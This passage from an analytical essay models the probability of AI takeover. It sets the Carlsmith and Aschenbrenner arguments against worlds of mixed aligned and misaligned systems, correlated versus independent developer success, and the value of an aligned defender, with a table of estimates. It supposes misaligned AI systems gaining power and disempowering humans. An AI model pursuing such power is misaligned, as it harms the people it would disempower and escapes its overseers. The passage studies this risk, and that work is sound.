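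The average probability of takeover falls to 20% only if aligned systems do well even when misaligned ones outnumber them. If they could hold off a minority but lost to any majority, the average would be 41%, and variety would make no difference. Carlsmith doubted that the narrow defensive systems Aschenbrenner hoped for would be enough, because systems able to make long plans may be systematically better at the tasks that bring power. He agreed that it would be very comforting if they turned out not to be.

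The crossover is at the midpoint only because each developer is as likely to succeed as to fail. If each has a 90% chance of success, the crossover falls to 21%, because without variety the systems would usually all have been aligned, and a mixed world is then more often a change for the worse. If each has only a 10% chance, it rises to 61%, because most mixed worlds would otherwise have had no aligned systems. The crossover also depends on the guesses for the risk in all-aligned and all-misaligned worlds. With the original 50% chance of success, lowering the risk in an all-misaligned world from 80% to 26% moves the crossover down to 14%.

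The calculation changes again if alignment depends on a shared method that developers use unevenly. In the earlier example, there was a 38% chance that all five systems would be misaligned, mostly because nobody had found a method. But if a method exists, most developers use it properly, so a typical mixed world has only one or two misaligned systems. Using the risks in the table above, the total probability of takeover is 34% if defence is fairly easy and 55% if attack is fairly easy. Nearly all of the 34% comes from worlds where no developer has an aligned system, so better defences would reduce it only slightly, while finding and sharing a method would reduce it much more.

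### What changes when one developer succeeds?

Suppose we pick one of the five developers and then learn that it has built an aligned system. This is evidence that other developers can succeed, and the system itself may help defend people. We can separate these two effects by imagining that the developer withholds its system at first, so that only the other four developers' systems are in use, and releases it later.

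| | Independent, mixed worlds 20% | Correlated, mixed worlds 20% | Independent, mixed worlds 70% | Correlated, mixed worlds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone hears of the success | 22.6% | 37.3% | 66.4% | 46.1% |
| Success known, system locked away | 22.6% | 6.1% | 66.4% | 14.9% |
| System released | 18.9% | 5.4% | 65.8% | 14.8% |

If the developers' outcomes are independent, learning that one has succeeded doesn't change our estimates for the other four, and the whole improvement comes from the added defender. If the outcomes are strongly correlated, almost all of the improvement comes from the evidence. One success then makes it very likely that the others have succeeded too, so there is little remaining risk for the added defender to reduce.

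The table probably understates the value of a defender, because it keeps the risk in a mixed world fixed. One more aligned system should make such a world somewhat safer.

A defender can be very valuable even among correlated developers if its success was a fluke. Suppose the developer aligned its system by an accident that nobody can repeat, so its success doesn't change our estimates for the other four. There is still a 41% chance that all four are misaligned, and releasing the aligned system would turn that world into a mixed one. If mixed worlds carry a 20% risk of takeover, the total risk would fall from 37.3% to 12.6%. If they carry a 70% risk, the total would start higher and fall only to 42%.

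In Carlsmith's argument, evidence that other developers can succeed affects the premise that alignment is difficult, while an added defender affects the premise about disempowerment. Suppose one developer's success lowers the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 25%. His estimate then falls from 5.1% to 3.2%. If the system can also defend people, and this lowers the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the estimate falls to 2.4%. Lowering the probability of disempowerment again because more developers now seem likely to succeed would count the same evidence twice. These estimates also leave out any risk in the case where alignment is not difficult, which is now more likely.

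One success may be weak evidence about the systems that matter most if the method works only on weaker systems or carries a high alignment tax. Other developers could then copy the method and still lose to a less restricted misaligned system, and the original developer's system might be too weak to defend anyone.

A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that even if the first sufficiently capable AI is aligned, every later one must also avoid catastrophic misalignment or be stopped by existing systems. If ten later developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system that would take over unless stopped, the chance that at least one of them builds one is 40%. If the first aligned system can stop nine out of ten such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 5%. For the same reduction without a defender,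 each developer would have to learn enough from the first success to cut its own chance of failure from 5% to 0.5%.
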